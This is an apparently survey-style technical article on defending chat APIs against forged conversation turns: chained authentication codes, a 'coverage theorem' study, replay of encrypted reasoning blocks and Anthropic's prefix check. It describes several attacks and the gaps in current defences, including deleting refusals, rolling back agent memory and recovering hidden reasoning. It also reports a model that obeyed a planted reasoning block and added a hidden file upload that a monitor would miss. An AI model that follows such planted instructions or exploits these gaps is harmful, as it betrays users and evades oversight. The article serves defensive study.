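Conversation text takes up little space. A conversation that fills a one-million-token input limit comes to about 4 megabytes, assuming four characters per token, so a million such conversations would need about 4 terabytes. Images and documents need much more, and Anthropic now accepts requests of up to 128 megabytes. Speed is probably the harder problem, because whichever server handles the next message must retrieve the history quickly, whereas with a stateless API the history arrives with the request.

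Keeping the history on the server also reduces traffic. Suppose a conversation has 100 rounds and each adds 1,000 tokens. A client that resends everything uploads 1,000 tokens in the first round, 2,000 in the second and so on, for a total of about 5 million. A client that sends only new messages uploads at most 100,000. The model still has to take the whole history into account, so the saving in computation is much smaller.

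Privacy is a more serious obstacle. Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's replies once it has answered. A history held on the server is retained data. Even a message thread, which Anthropic deletes within an hour of its last use, outlasts the request that created it. If storage were compulsory, a provider would have to either stop offering these customers the model or exempt them, which would leave them free to forge turns.

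Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and customers with zero data retention can't use them unless Anthropic expressly authorises it. This weakens the privacy objection to server-held history for these two models, since the provider keeps the data anyway. But keeping a copy of a conversation doesn't mean using it as the history, and developers can still send Fable 5.2 the earlier turns themselves.

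Customers who need zero data retention can store the history on their own servers, which stops their visitors from forging turns. The provider still has to trust the history the customer sends. It can check that history without storing it by signing each turn and leaving the text with the client.

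## Hashes and authentication codes that reveal a changed history

The provider can check a history that the client carries by sending a short code with each reply, computed from the conversation so far. The client returns the code with its next request, and the provider checks that it matches the text. Microsoft calls signing the history a more scalable fix than storing it, since the provider has to keep only a secret key, however many conversations its customers have.

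### From a hash to a keyed code

The simplest code of this kind is a hash, a short value computed from a text. Changing any byte of the text changes the hash. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a text of any length into 32 bytes. Two different texts can have the same hash, but there is no known practical way to find such a pair.

A hash reveals a changed history if the provider keeps the hash, but not if the client carries it, because hash functions are public and a client that rewrites an assistant turn can compute the hash of the new history. When Giovanny and colleagues tested a similar case, in which an intruder changed a stored history and then replaced the stored hash to match, their check missed the change in all 20 sessions.

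The provider can close this gap with a message authentication code, a fingerprint that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The most common construction, HMAC, applies a hash function H twice:

HMAC(K, text) = H(K₂ ∥ H(K₁ ∥ text))

Here K₁ and K₂ are two values derived from the secret key K, and ∥ means that one string follows another. The outer hash prevents a forgery that would be possible if the key were put in front of the text and the two were hashed once with SHA-256. Someone who knew the result and the length of the input could then compute a valid code for a longer text that begins with the original, without knowing the key. In a chat, that could let a client add a forged turn to the end of a genuine history.

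The provider both issues and checks the authentication codes, so one secret key is enough. A digital signature uses a private key for signing and a public key for checking, so other people can check it too. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses signatures so that courts and auditors can verify a chatbot conversation without relying on the provider's word.

### Chaining the turns

If each turn had its own separate code, a user could still drop a refusal from the middle of a conversation, reorder the replies or bring in a reply from another chat. Every code would be valid. Sending back a genuine piece of history where it doesn't belong is a replay, and the provider can prevent most replays by making each code depend on the one before it:

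cᵢ = HMAC(K, cᵢ₋₁ ∥ account ∥ conversation ∥ i ∥ roleᵢ ∥ textᵢ)

In this formula, cᵢ is the code for turn i, and c₀ is a fixed starting value. Including the role prevents anyone from relabelling a user's message as the model's. The conversation identifier, which the server must choose itself, ties the turn to one chat, and the account identifier stops one customer from using another's transcript. The position i is partly redundant because the previous code already fixes the order, but it adds almost no overhead and guards against software bugs.

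The server also has to make clear where each field ends. Otherwise account 12 with conversation 34 would produce the same string as account 123 with conversation 4. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026), a system for protecting the long-term memory of AI agents, prevents this by putting the length of the company's name before the name and giving every other field a fixed length.

When a request arrives, the server recomputes the codes from the first turn to the last and compares the final result with the code the client sent. If they match, it accepts the new message, but only as a user turn. The model replies, and the server returns codes for the new message and the reply. The client needs only the latest code to continue the conversation, but it can keep the earlier ones to branch from earlier turns.

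The knock-knock joke shows what happens when someone changes the second turn. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones. For the original joke, the server issued:

c₁ = HMAC(K, c₀ ∥ account ∥ conversation ∥ 1 ∥ user ∥ "knock knock.") = 7c1e

c₂ = HMAC(K, 7c1e ∥ account ∥ conversation ∥ 2 ∥ assistant ∥ "Who's there?") = a940

c₃ = HMAC(K, a940 ∥ account ∥ conversation ∥ 3 ∥ user ∥ "Orange.") = 58f7

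The client then replaces the assistant's line and sends the history back.

| Turn | Text the client sends back | Code issued earlier | Code the server now computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | knock knock. | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Sorry, I only do riddles. | a940 | 3bd2 |
| 3 | Orange. | 58f7 | e06c |

The third turn has the same text as before, but its code no longer matches because the server computed it from 3bd2 instead of a940. Every later turn would fail for the same reason. This works only if the server computes the chain itself. If it accepted a940 from the client as the second code, the third turn would pass, and a server that checked only the latest turn would miss the forgery.

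An application can run the same scheme with its own key to protect itself from its visitors. The eight vulnerable website plugins that Kaya and colleagues found could have used it while still keeping the history in the browser. The application would also need to issue codes for assistant turns that the model didn't write, such as the opening greeting that site owners often write in advance ("Hi! How can I help you?").

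Existing checks on a model's returned reasoning use a related method. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says the signature attached to the reasoning is a hash of all the messages in the conversation.

### What a valid code doesn't prove

A valid code shows that the provider issued it for exactly this sequence of turns, but not that the conversation ended there. A user who deletes a refusal from the end of the history can send the remaining turns with the code issued for them earlier, which is still valid. The chain reveals a missing refusal only if the user keeps something that came after it.

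*ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can get past two defences by restoring an old version of an AI agent's memory. In the test, the agent's memory file first approved an outside company's code-review service, and a later update forbade sending that service confidential code. The attacker then restored the old file. One existing defence signs every memory entry, but the agent still sent the service confidential code in all ten trials because the old entries had valid signatures. Another defence, which stores fingerprints of approved tools alongside the memory, also failed all ten trials because the attacker restored the old fingerprints with the file.

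Jin and colleagues' own system blocked the attack every time. Before each task, it compares the agent's memory and tools with a fingerprint of their latest approved state. Separate protected machines store this fingerprint where the attacker can't reach it. A chat provider could do something similar by storing the latest code for each conversation. A million codes would take only 32 megabytes, plus the identifiers. But the provider would also have to record permitted branches, or it would reject people who go back to an earlier message for ordinary reasons. A user could also start a new conversation and make the refused request there.

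A valid code also doesn't show that the content is true. Saidi points out that a false claim can be correctly signed. In his experiment, he planted 500 false passages in an agent's memory, aimed at 100 questions. The system retrieves only memories whose records pass a cryptographic check, but the false passages had valid records and so passed. They appeared among the top five results for 94 of the questions, and the agent answered 40% correctly. When Saidi turned on labels from a classifier that looks for planted material, no false passages reached the top five and accuracy rose to 65%.

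If a user asks the model to repeat a sentence and it does, the provider will issue a valid code for that assistant turn, which is genuine even though the user chose the words. The provider will also issue valid codes for a conversation that someone has gradually steered towards harm, as in Salmani and Lewis's experiment.

### The coverage theorem

In November 2026, Giovanny and colleagues tried to define which attacks such checks can catch. They divide a chat system into three layers that an attacker might write to, and assign each attack to the layer the attacker must be able to change for it to work. For example, an attack belongs to the storage layer, regardless of its wording, if locking the stored history would defeat it on every model.

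| Layer | Example used in the tests | Defence | Claimed protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage: earlier turns | The model's earlier answer now states that 1 + 1 = 1 | Compare the history with a stored hash | Catches every change |
| Content: documents, tool results, cited sources | A fake journal article makes the same claim | Compare each item with a list of expected sources and roles | Catches forgeries that show in the source record |
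| Instruction: the current prompt | The prompt orders the model to treat the claim as true | Filter suspicious instructions | Reduces the attack, with some false alarms |

The coverage theorem applies to atomic attacks, which make a single change to one layer in one turn. It states that the defences block every atomic attack on the storage and content layers without raising false alarms there. For the storage layer, any change to the history changes its hash, so the check catches it. An unaltered history keeps the same hash, so the check never flags it. This proof doesn't depend on which model is running or what the changed text is about.

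For the content layer, the proof supports a weaker claim than the theorem states. It covers only forgeries with a missing or inconsistent source record. If an attacker has taken over a legitimate source, its documents have correct records and pass the check, an exception acknowledged in the proof.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker can't reach the stored hashes, the list of sources, any secret keys or the model's internals, and that the software assembling the history is honest. The 20 missed cases in which the attacker replaced the hash break the first of these assumptions, so they don't contradict the theorem, but they do show how much the defence depends on where the hash is stored. A keyed code would make a plain replacement fail, although an intruder could still restore an old history together with its old code.

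Much of the theorem follows from its definitions, as the paper partly acknowledges. Its practical value is that it prompts developers, before they choose a defence, to ask which part of the system an attacker can write to.

Giovanny and colleagues also claim informally that nothing outside the model can detect instruction-layer attacks without false alarms, but their argument doesn't establish this. They argue that two differently worded prompts can have the same effect on the model, so a filter that doesn't run the model can't tell them apart. But a filter can detect the difference in wording, and it wouldn't need to separate two prompts that are equally harmful. The claim may well be true in practice, since people have legitimate reasons to give forceful instructions.

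### How the defences performed

The researchers ran 3,249 test sessions, most of them 15 turns long. The first four turns were ordinary, the attack came at the fifth, and the rest showed whether the model adopted the false claim. The claims covered ten subjects and were mostly simple, such as "Kyoto is the capital of Japan."

The hash check caught all 126 changes to the stored history on Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite and all 126 on GPT-5.4 Mini. It flagged none of 600 sessions with unaltered histories. In a simulation of one agent passing its memory to another, it caught all 40 changes and flagged no clean transfers. These results confirm that the software worked, but they add little evidence about hashing itself because they were already predictable from the mathematics. Testing a second model adds even less, since the check doesn't involve the model.

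In a more informative comparison, the researchers tested three cryptographic checks and four older, well-known prompt-injection defences against the same attacks.

| Defence | Changed histories caught | Instruction attacks caught | Benign sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash, signature or ledger | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Marking off untrusted text | 10% | 100% | 45% |
| Repeating the task after the text | 10% | 100% | 35% |
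| Warning the model about injected instructions | 10% | 100% | 35% |
| Testing whether the model still follows a known instruction | 10% | 100% | 50% |

The older defences raised false alarms because they reacted to phrases such as "peer-reviewed", which also occur in ordinary conversation. Each percentage in the last column comes from only 20 sessions, so the true rate behind the 35% figures could be from 18 to 57%. Some of these techniques normally rewrite the prompt rather than flag it, so the rates may also depend on how the researchers turned them into detectors.

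Newer filters that check where an instruction came from did better. They cut adoption of the falsehood to between 0 and 1.2% of turns and flagged no benign sessions. But when the researchers reworded the instruction as a plain statement of accepted fact, the model adopted the falsehood in 48 to 50% of turns with these filters and 49% without them.

The researchers either split a false claim into harmless-looking fragments that had no effect on their own and delivered them separately, or planted a forged chain of reasoning. None of the three defences flagged anything in 120 sessions. Gemini adopted the split claim in 19.5% of turns with three fragments, 30.0% with six and 34.1% with ten. The forged reasoning had no effect on either model tested. A chained code would offer no protection against the split claim if its fragments arrived in genuine turns.

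### False beliefs and harmful answers

All these tests measure whether a model adopts a false premise, not whether it gives a harmful answer it should have refused. The difference matters because changing the stored history barely misled these models, even with no defence. The table shows the share of turns in which they adopted the false premise.

| Model | What the attacker changed | No defence | With the hash check |
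|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite | An earlier answer | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite | Earlier reasoning | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | An earlier answer | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Earlier reasoning | 5.6% | 4.7% |

By contrast, ordering the models to accept the falsehood worked in 94.0% of turns on Gemini and 84.2% on GLM. The hash check caught every changed history, but those changes rarely succeeded even without it. The test questions also repeated the falsehood in the user's next message, where a history check can't remove it. In the arithmetic version of the reasoning attack, the replaced answer was correct, and only the user's question contained the error.

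A second set of tests better indicates the possible benefit. The researchers built 35 memory-poisoning cases from the published description of another benchmark. The model adopted the false content in 27 cases without a defence and in 13 with the hash check. The check flagged 21 cases, and the other 14 involved no change to stored data.

These results don't show how many jailbreaks a hash would stop. Models have good reason to reject the claim that 1 + 1 = 1, whoever appears to have made it, whereas Microsoft used a single forged turn to obtain forbidden material from nearly every model it tested. The perfect detection rate should carry over to forged compliance, because a hash doesn't depend on what the text is about. The reduction in adoption was small, but it should differ for jailbreaks, where the benefit could be much larger. Measuring that benefit would require running the same harmful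 requests with a forged history, with and without the check.

### Whether "no false positives" survives ordinary editing

The 600 sessions without a false alarm all had histories that nobody had changed. Giovanny and colleagues didn't test any in which a user fixed a typo, shortened a reply or inserted an example answer. Their proof shows that the check catches every change, so it will flag innocent edits too. Its false positive rate in real use is therefore at least the share of legitimate conversations with an edited history. That share depends on the product and could be high among developers.

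If 2% of legitimate conversations contained an innocent edit and 0.1% of all conversations contained a hostile one, about 95% of the alarms would be false. Even a perfect hash function would not reduce that share, because it detects only whether the text changed, not why.

Software can also alter a history by accident. A program might remove a trailing space, or store an accented letter as two characters instead of one, and the authentication code would no longer match even though the conversation looks identical. *MutMem* had this problem in a different setting, and its successor, *MutMem-V2* (2026), specifies the exact bytes to hash. Independent versions in Node and Python gave the same verdict and main reason in all 72 test outcomes.

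Users need a legitimate way to edit a conversation, and VCT offers one for chat products. It hashes each question and answer together with the hash of the preceding exchange, the model's settings, any files and the time. When a user edits a question or asks for a new answer, VCT starts a new branch from the last shared exchange and keeps the old one. Both branches are valid, and the record shows that both exist. VCT stores the full conversation on the server, but a provider could issue authentication codes for branches in the same way and leave the text with the client.

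That covers edits to a user's own questions but not to the model's answers. For those, the provider would need to let the client declare a change. Saidi's system accepts a change to a memory's retrieval weight only if it is signed with an authorised key, and Jin and colleagues let a trusted user approve updates to an agent's instructions. A chat provider could similarly issue a new code for an edited answer and mark it as written by the client. Only undeclared edits would then raise an alarm, and these should be much rarer among honest users. The provider would still have to decide what to do when a declared edit makes the model appear to have agreed to something harmful.

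### What the checks cost to run

Published overhead figures vary widely, partly because the systems do different amounts of work.

| Source | Work measured | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Giovanny and colleagues | Checking the history at each turn | 11.6% and 13.8% more time per turn on two models |
| Jin and colleagues | Comparing an agent's state with a remote record and saving updates | 2–7% more time per coding task |
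| Saidi | Signing and storing one memory change | 4.9 milliseconds and 966 bytes |
| Xing and colleagues | Updating and signing an account's records | About 0.3 milliseconds with one conversation, 7 with 100, and 0.9% more storage |

The largest figures for added time are probably misleading. Giovanny and colleagues aimed for less than 5% and reported that they missed it. But they also say the hashing itself takes microseconds, and hashing a short conversation couldn't have lengthened the typical GLM turn from 20.1 to 23.4 seconds. The more likely cause is variation in the model provider's response times, which could completely hide the time the check adds.

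Jin and colleagues removed that variation from their 2–7% figure. Their system added 0.6 to 1.0 seconds per coding task, mostly for hashing and saving the agent's state on its own machine. The added time per step grew with the size of the state, from about 23 milliseconds at 733 kilobytes to about 75 milliseconds at 2.9 megabytes. They suggest using a hash chain to reduce this, since a system that keeps the earlier text under its own control would only have to hash what was new.

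A stateless API must check the whole history on every request, because the client sends all the text again and may have changed any part of it. This adds little delay. A server that hashes 500 megabytes a second would need about 8 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte history, while the model typically takes seconds to reply. Protecting the secret key and replacing it from time to time is harder. Anyone who steals the key can forge any conversation, and if the provider discards an old key too soon, conversations that depend on it will fail the check.

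### Why open-weight models are different

All of this assumes that the provider runs the software between the client and the model, which isn't the case for a downloaded open-weight model. For such models, Microsoft proposes a new input design in which the model itself would reject any history with an invalid signature.

If a model is downloaded and run on the user's own machine, any secret signing key inside the download would be available to everyone who had the file. With digital signatures, the model could contain only the public key, which can check signatures but not make them. But something on the user's machine would still have to sign the model's genuine replies, and whoever controls the machine could have it sign forged turns as well. They could also retrain the model to ignore the signatures.

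Special hardware could keep the signing key out of the owner's reach. Jin and colleagues run their checks in protected areas of Intel processors that the rest of the machine can't read. This could help a company protect its own agents from intruders. It wouldn't stop someone from jailbreaking a downloaded model, because they can run it on ordinary hardware. If a company offers an open-weight model through its own API, chained codes would protect that service as well as they protect a closed model.

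## Tying encrypted reasoning to the conversation that produced it

Anthropic brought a check for edited conversation histories into wide commercial use in 2026. The company built it to protect the hidden reasoning its models write before they answer, so its API checks for edits only when the client sends some of that reasoning back. Someone can still send an edited conversation by leaving the reasoning out.

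### Why clients carry reasoning they can't read

Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Providers show customers at most a summary of this reasoning, mainly because competitors could train their own models on the full text. The reasoning can also contain harmful details that the model leaves out of its answer.

A model needs its earlier reasoning when it continues a task, especially if it stopped partway to use a tool such as a web search. With a stateless API, the client has to supply that reasoning along with the rest of the history, so providers send it to the client encrypted. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* calls each encrypted piece a thinking block. OpenAI offers encrypted reasoning to API developers whose conversations it doesn't store. Google's equivalent, described in *Thought signatures*, is an encrypted field attached to parts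 of the model's response.

No provider had published the details of its encryption by July 2026. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, describe it as authenticated encryption with associated data, a standard method that works roughly like this:

ciphertext, tag = Encrypt(K, nonce, reasoning, context)

K is the provider's secret key, and the nonce is a number that the provider uses only once. The context is information that the provider wants to protect but not hide, such as the model's name. The tag is an authentication code that covers both the reasoning and the context. To decrypt a block, the provider must supply the same context again. If the block or the context has changed, the tag won't match and decryption fails.

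Clients therefore can't alter a block, but whether they can reuse one depends on the context. If the context contains only the model's name and a version number, a block from one conversation will also decrypt in another. As with chained authentication codes, the provider can prevent this by adding an account identifier or a hash of the preceding messages to the context.

### How reuse became a security problem

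In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green reported on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that OpenAI and Anthropic rejected any encrypted reasoning block he had altered but accepted unaltered blocks in the wrong order, in new sessions and even in a different account. OpenAI also accepted blocks from a different model, while Anthropic was stricter about this. Green inferred that each company was probably protecting all its customers' reasoning with a single key.

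An API can accept a block without the model using it, and most of Green's replays had no visible effect. In one test, though, GPT-5.5 produced a social security number from a block replayed in a new session on a different account. Green suspected that someone could extract more sensitive material this way but couldn't show it. When he had told a model to keep something from the user, it mostly still withheld it after he moved the block.

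Green reported his findings to both companies. OpenAI told him it couldn't reproduce them, and he sent his scripts too late to change that. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications in replays, though it might add a warning to its developer documentation. Green thought this was reasonable but still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts.

In August, Panfilov and colleagues showed that reusing encrypted reasoning blocks outside their original context could expose the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They had no originals to compare with the recovered text, so they compared its length with the amount of reasoning each provider had billed for. They report that 82 to 89% of the recovered texts, depending on the provider, were within 5% of the expected length.

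Part of the problem was that providers let many models read the same encrypted reasoning blocks, so each block was only as private as the least protected model that could read it. In July, every Gemini model in the study could read every other's reasoning, and the GPT-5.6 models could read reasoning from all earlier GPT generations tested. Claude models could also read each other's reasoning, except that no other Claude model could read Claude Fable 5's.

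Publishing encrypted reasoning can also expose private information. People often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, including the encrypted blocks. From 6,708 such logs, Panfilov and colleagues recovered 704 private items belonging to real users, including 62 API keys and 33 passwords. Sixty-four of the items did not appear in the visible conversation. Some users may have deleted them from the text before publishing, without being able to delete them from the encrypted reasoning.

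In one example, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a harmless answer while its hidden reasoning contained harmful details, so exposing the reasoning got around the refusal. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol treated a reasoning block from a different conversation as its own earlier thinking. The block contained a planted instruction, and the model followed it, adding a hidden file upload to a script the user had requested. Such a history is false even though every block in it is genuine, and a monitor that reads only the visible messages would find nothing suspicious.

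### The proposed fixes and the actual ones

Panfilov and colleagues propose several fixes. The simplest is to put the user's identifier in the context, so that a block of encrypted reasoning fails in anyone else's account. A provider could also include a hash of the whole preceding conversation, which would expose any edit but would interfere with compaction and with switching models mid-conversation.

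To avoid this, they suggest a looser chain, in which the context of each block depends on the block before it:

context for block n + 1 = H(user ∥ session ∥ H(reasoning in block n ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁)

The salts are extra values that the provider mixes in before hashing. The chain ties a block to its user, its session and the preceding reasoning. But the formula leaves out the visible text, so someone could rewrite one of the model's replies without breaking the chain. The chain would make large-scale theft of reasoning harder but do very little against forged turns.

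The paper also suggests that a server should never accept the same block twice. Taken literally, this rule would break ordinary conversations on a stateless API, because the client resends earlier blocks with every request. The server could instead keep the reasoning and give the client only a random identifier, but this raises the same storage and privacy problems as a server-held history.

All three providers acknowledged the report, and the researchers could no longer make their attacks work. Panfilov and colleagues say the providers largely solved the problem by tightening validation, for example so that a block works only with the model and in the conversation that produced it.

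Anthropic's current rules are looser than that for some models. Every Claude model can still read blocks from Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those families. Other defences have probably helped stop the attacks in those cases. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs, and some of its newer models may refuse requests to reveal their reasoning.

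### What the prefix check compares

Anthropic calls its rules for returned reasoning "preserved thinking". The main one is the prefix check, which tests whether anything before a thinking block has changed since Claude produced the block. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Preserved thinking*, the check covers the system prompt, any tool definitions and every earlier message.

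Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* specifies which edits count as changes. Reordering or deleting an earlier turn counts if the client keeps later blocks. When a message links to an image or document, the check covers the file's contents, so nobody can swap the file behind the link. Compaction on Anthropic's own servers doesn't count as a change. The client may also remove the oldest thinking blocks, but removing one from the middle invalidates all those after it.

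Suppose the knock-knock joke has continued to "Orange who?" and Claude has produced a thinking block before each of its two replies. The table shows how Anthropic's rules apply to several changes a client might make before its next request.

| Change | Block before "Who's there?" | Block before "Orange who?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Valid | Valid |
| The system prompt is different | Fails | Fails |
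| "Who's there?" becomes "Sorry, I only do riddles." | Valid | Fails |
| "Orange who?" becomes "I give up." | Valid | Valid |
| The client deletes "Orange." and "Orange who?" | Valid | Deleted with its reply |
| "Who's there?" becomes "Sorry, I only do riddles.", and the client leaves out both blocks | Not sent | Not sent |

Changing "Who's there?" invalidates the second reasoning block, which came after that reply, but changing "Orange who?" invalidates nothing, because the model reasons before it replies and there is no later block yet. Under the rules as Anthropic describes them, the most recent reply is unprotected until the model produces another reasoning block. As with a chained authentication code, deleting the end of the conversation also passes the check, so someone can remove a refusal they have just received.

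If a block fails the check, the API can return an error stating that the block "is bound to a different conversation." Developers can instead ask the API to drop the failing blocks. Claude then answers without that reasoning, and the response lists what the API removed. This keeps the reasoning out of the edited conversation, but the edited messages still reach the model in full. Anthropic recommends this option only as a stopgap, partly because Claude may use many more tokens without its earlier reasoning.

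### Limits on models and accounts

Anthropic also restricts which models can read a block. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 can read each other's reasoning and that of many other Claude models, but no other model can read theirs. If a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, the API drops Fable's blocks and the request still succeeds. The blocks work again if the conversation returns to Fable 5.2 and the client has kept them.

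On four of the newest models, a block also works only in the account that produced it or in a linked account. In any other account, the API drops the block without an error. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help article with the same title as the developer page, gives two reasons for this rule. It makes a shared or leaked transcript less likely to expose the reasoning inside it. It also makes it harder for people to continue distillation from a new account after Anthropic bans their old one.

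On Anthropic's own API, an account covers a customer's whole organisation. If a company runs a public chatbot, all its visitors' conversations belong to the same account, so the account rule can't stop one visitor from using a block from another visitor's conversation. The company has to keep visitors from inserting blocks into the message stream, or rely on the prefix check to reject them.

### The rollout from new accounts to all accounts

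Anthropic started with Claude Fable 5.1 and enforced the prefix check only for accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because, it says, new accounts had the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse. For older accounts, the API recorded a mismatch but acted on it only if the developer had opted in.

Each major release after that included the check. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on September 22, Sonnet 5.5 on September 28 and Haiku 5.5 on October 7, all with enforcement for new accounts. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9 and were the first models to enforce it for every account.

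| Model | Accounts subject to the prefix check | Other accounts can use its blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | New accounts | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | New accounts | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | New accounts | No, unless linked |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | New accounts | No, unless linked |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | All accounts | No, unless linked |

The rule for new accounts left a large gap at first, since anyone with an older account could keep editing histories on the first four models. OpenRouter, which resells access to models from many companies, warns that enforcement on Fable 5.1 depends on which provider serves the request. Some providers returned the error and others did not yet, and OpenRouter tells developers not to rely on edits succeeding.

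### How much this helps against jailbreaks

Anthropic presents preserved thinking as protection against distillation. It says a user could get Claude to reveal its reasoning by editing the conversation before an encrypted block. The company also sees a safety benefit, because a model trained on that reasoning can acquire Claude's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

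The check does much less to stop someone from jailbreaking Claude itself. Anthropic requires clients to return thinking blocks only while the model is using tools. In an ordinary chat, clients can leave out the blocks from earlier turns, so the prefix check has nothing to compare. Someone who invents a whole conversation has no blocks to return. Preserved thinking therefore wouldn't stop the invented turn in Microsoft's attack from reaching the model.

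An attacker who rewrites Claude's refusal as agreement would probably want to remove the original thinking block anyway, because it may still contain Claude's reasons for refusing.

A client can also append an assistant turn that Claude didn't write. Anthropic permits this so that developers can use several companies' models in one conversation. The outside turn is added as ordinary text, and Claude's earlier thinking blocks remain valid because nothing before the turn has changed. When Claude next thinks, the new block is tied to a history that includes the outside turn. From then on, the check protects that turn from alteration just as it protects Claude's own replies.

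Preserved thinking should be more effective against attacks that use the reasoning itself. It can stop someone from planting a block from one conversation in another, as Panfilov and colleagues did with the hidden file upload. Harmful details that Claude considered but left out of its answer also become harder to recover. In long tool-use tasks, an attacker who edits the history may lose reasoning that the model needs to do the work well, though the option to drop failing blocks still lets the attacker try the edited history without that reasoning.

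A provider could also use the mismatches to decide which conversations to review more closely, although innocent edits would cause many of the mismatches and an attacker could avoid them by sending no blocks.

Neither Anthropic nor Panfilov and colleagues report how these checks affect the success rate of forged turns. Judging from their design, the checks probably have almost no effect on simple text attacks. To stop those, Anthropic would have to require proof that Claude wrote each assistant turn, including the visible reply. A thinking block can't provide that proof by itself, because Claude produces it before the reply and sometimes skips it for simple requests. An authentication code issued after each reply could provide it.

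Even a perfect check on reuse can't make the reasoning completely secret. The model must read its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, so someone may still persuade the model to repeat some of it. Panfilov and colleagues call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" for this reason and recommend also training models to refuse requests to repeat their reasoning.

### What OpenAI and Google have documented

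The clearest public evidence of how OpenAI restricts the reuse of encrypted reasoning comes from error messages. Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) of LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to many model providers, described one in February. When some of their users spread requests across several OpenAI accounts or regions of Microsoft's cloud, follow-up requests failed because the encrypted reasoning belonged to a different organisation. A user in *Codex App*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, got the same error after switching a coding session from a ChatGPT login to an API key.

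These errors are hard to reconcile with Green's success in moving blocks between accounts three months after the LiteLLM report. His accounts might have belonged to the same organisation, but that wouldn't explain how Panfilov and colleagues later read blocks that strangers had published, including some from an OpenAI model. OpenAI was probably enforcing the restriction only on some services or types of request.

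A reply in the forum thread suggests that the session can continue only if the user deletes the reasoning from the files on their computer. This is much the same gap as Anthropic's, since the restriction applies to the encrypted reasoning and the visible conversation can continue without it.

Google's rules focus more on whether the reasoning is present. Gemini 3 models return an error if the client leaves out a required thought signature during function calling, which is when the model asks software to run a tool. Google validates only the current turn, which starts with the user's latest ordinary message. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* gives better function calling performance as the reason for the requirement and doesn't present it as a security measure.

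Requiring a signature is closer to what a defence against forged turns would need, because a client can't avoid the check by leaving the signature out. If Google extended the requirement to every assistant turn and tied each signature to the visible text, an invented reply would fail because it had no valid signature. At present, the requirement doesn't cover forged replies from earlier in the conversation.

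## Whether models recognise words they did not write

If a model could distinguish its own words from somebody else's, it could flag a forged turn without a secret key or a stored copy of the conversation. It has no record of its past replies, so it would have to judge from the text. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' self-knowledge, calls this ability "amnesic" because it relies on statistical regularities rather than recall.

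Many models fail even a basic test of recognising their own messages. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) asked 25 models whether the previous message came from "you" (the model), the user or the system. Only seven answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often after their own messages than after user or system messages.

### The possible cues

One cue is improbability. As a model reads a history, it computes how likely each possible next token is, and the text it writes itself usually consists of tokens it finds likely. The average surprise of a passage of n tokens is

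surprise = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(tokenᵢ | everything before it)

A passage averages 1 bit of surprisal per token if each token had a probability of 1/2, and 4 bits if each had a probability of 1/16. After "knock knock.", a model would assign a probability close to 1 to "Who's there?" and a low probability to "Sorry, I only do riddles." Surprisal is probably a weaker sign of forgery later in a long forged reply, because its opening makes a matching continuation likely.

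Models also seem to have a recognisable style. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), earlier research found that some chat-trained models can identify their own writing out of context, while base models, which lack that training, cannot. Chat-trained models' next-token predictions also become more certain when they write as the assistant.

A forged turn may also express a preference the model doesn't normally have, or conflict with the reply the model was about to generate. Detecting that conflict doesn't require memory, because when the client sends the history back, the model processes it again and recomputes its internal activity at every position, including the point just before the assistant's turn. If that activity points towards one reply and the history contains another, the model could in principle detect the mismatch.

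### Planting a matching intention

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this last cue in 2025, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically said it was an accident.

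Lindsey then repeated the test after adding the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 said it had intended the word and made up a reason for having thought of it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the matching pattern reduced how often the model called the word an accident. Adding the pattern later, while the model read the follow-up question, had no similar effect.

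The timing matters because a model might judge whether it meant a word either by rereading the sentence and working out again what it would have said, or by using the activity it computed before the reply. The experiment at least partly supports the second explanation. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in many of the other models.

Lindsey calls such abilities "highly unreliable and context-dependent". A random word is also much easier to spot than a plausible forged reply. An attacker who can edit only text can't plant an internal pattern directly, but might get a similar effect by forging several turns in a row, so that each one leads the model to expect the next.

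### A test with trivial preferences

The most detailed test of commercial models appears in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, June 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Constellation, an AI safety research centre. The paper defines prefill awareness as a model's ability to distinguish its own past output from text that someone inserted or changed. It uses "prefill" to cover complete forged turns as well.

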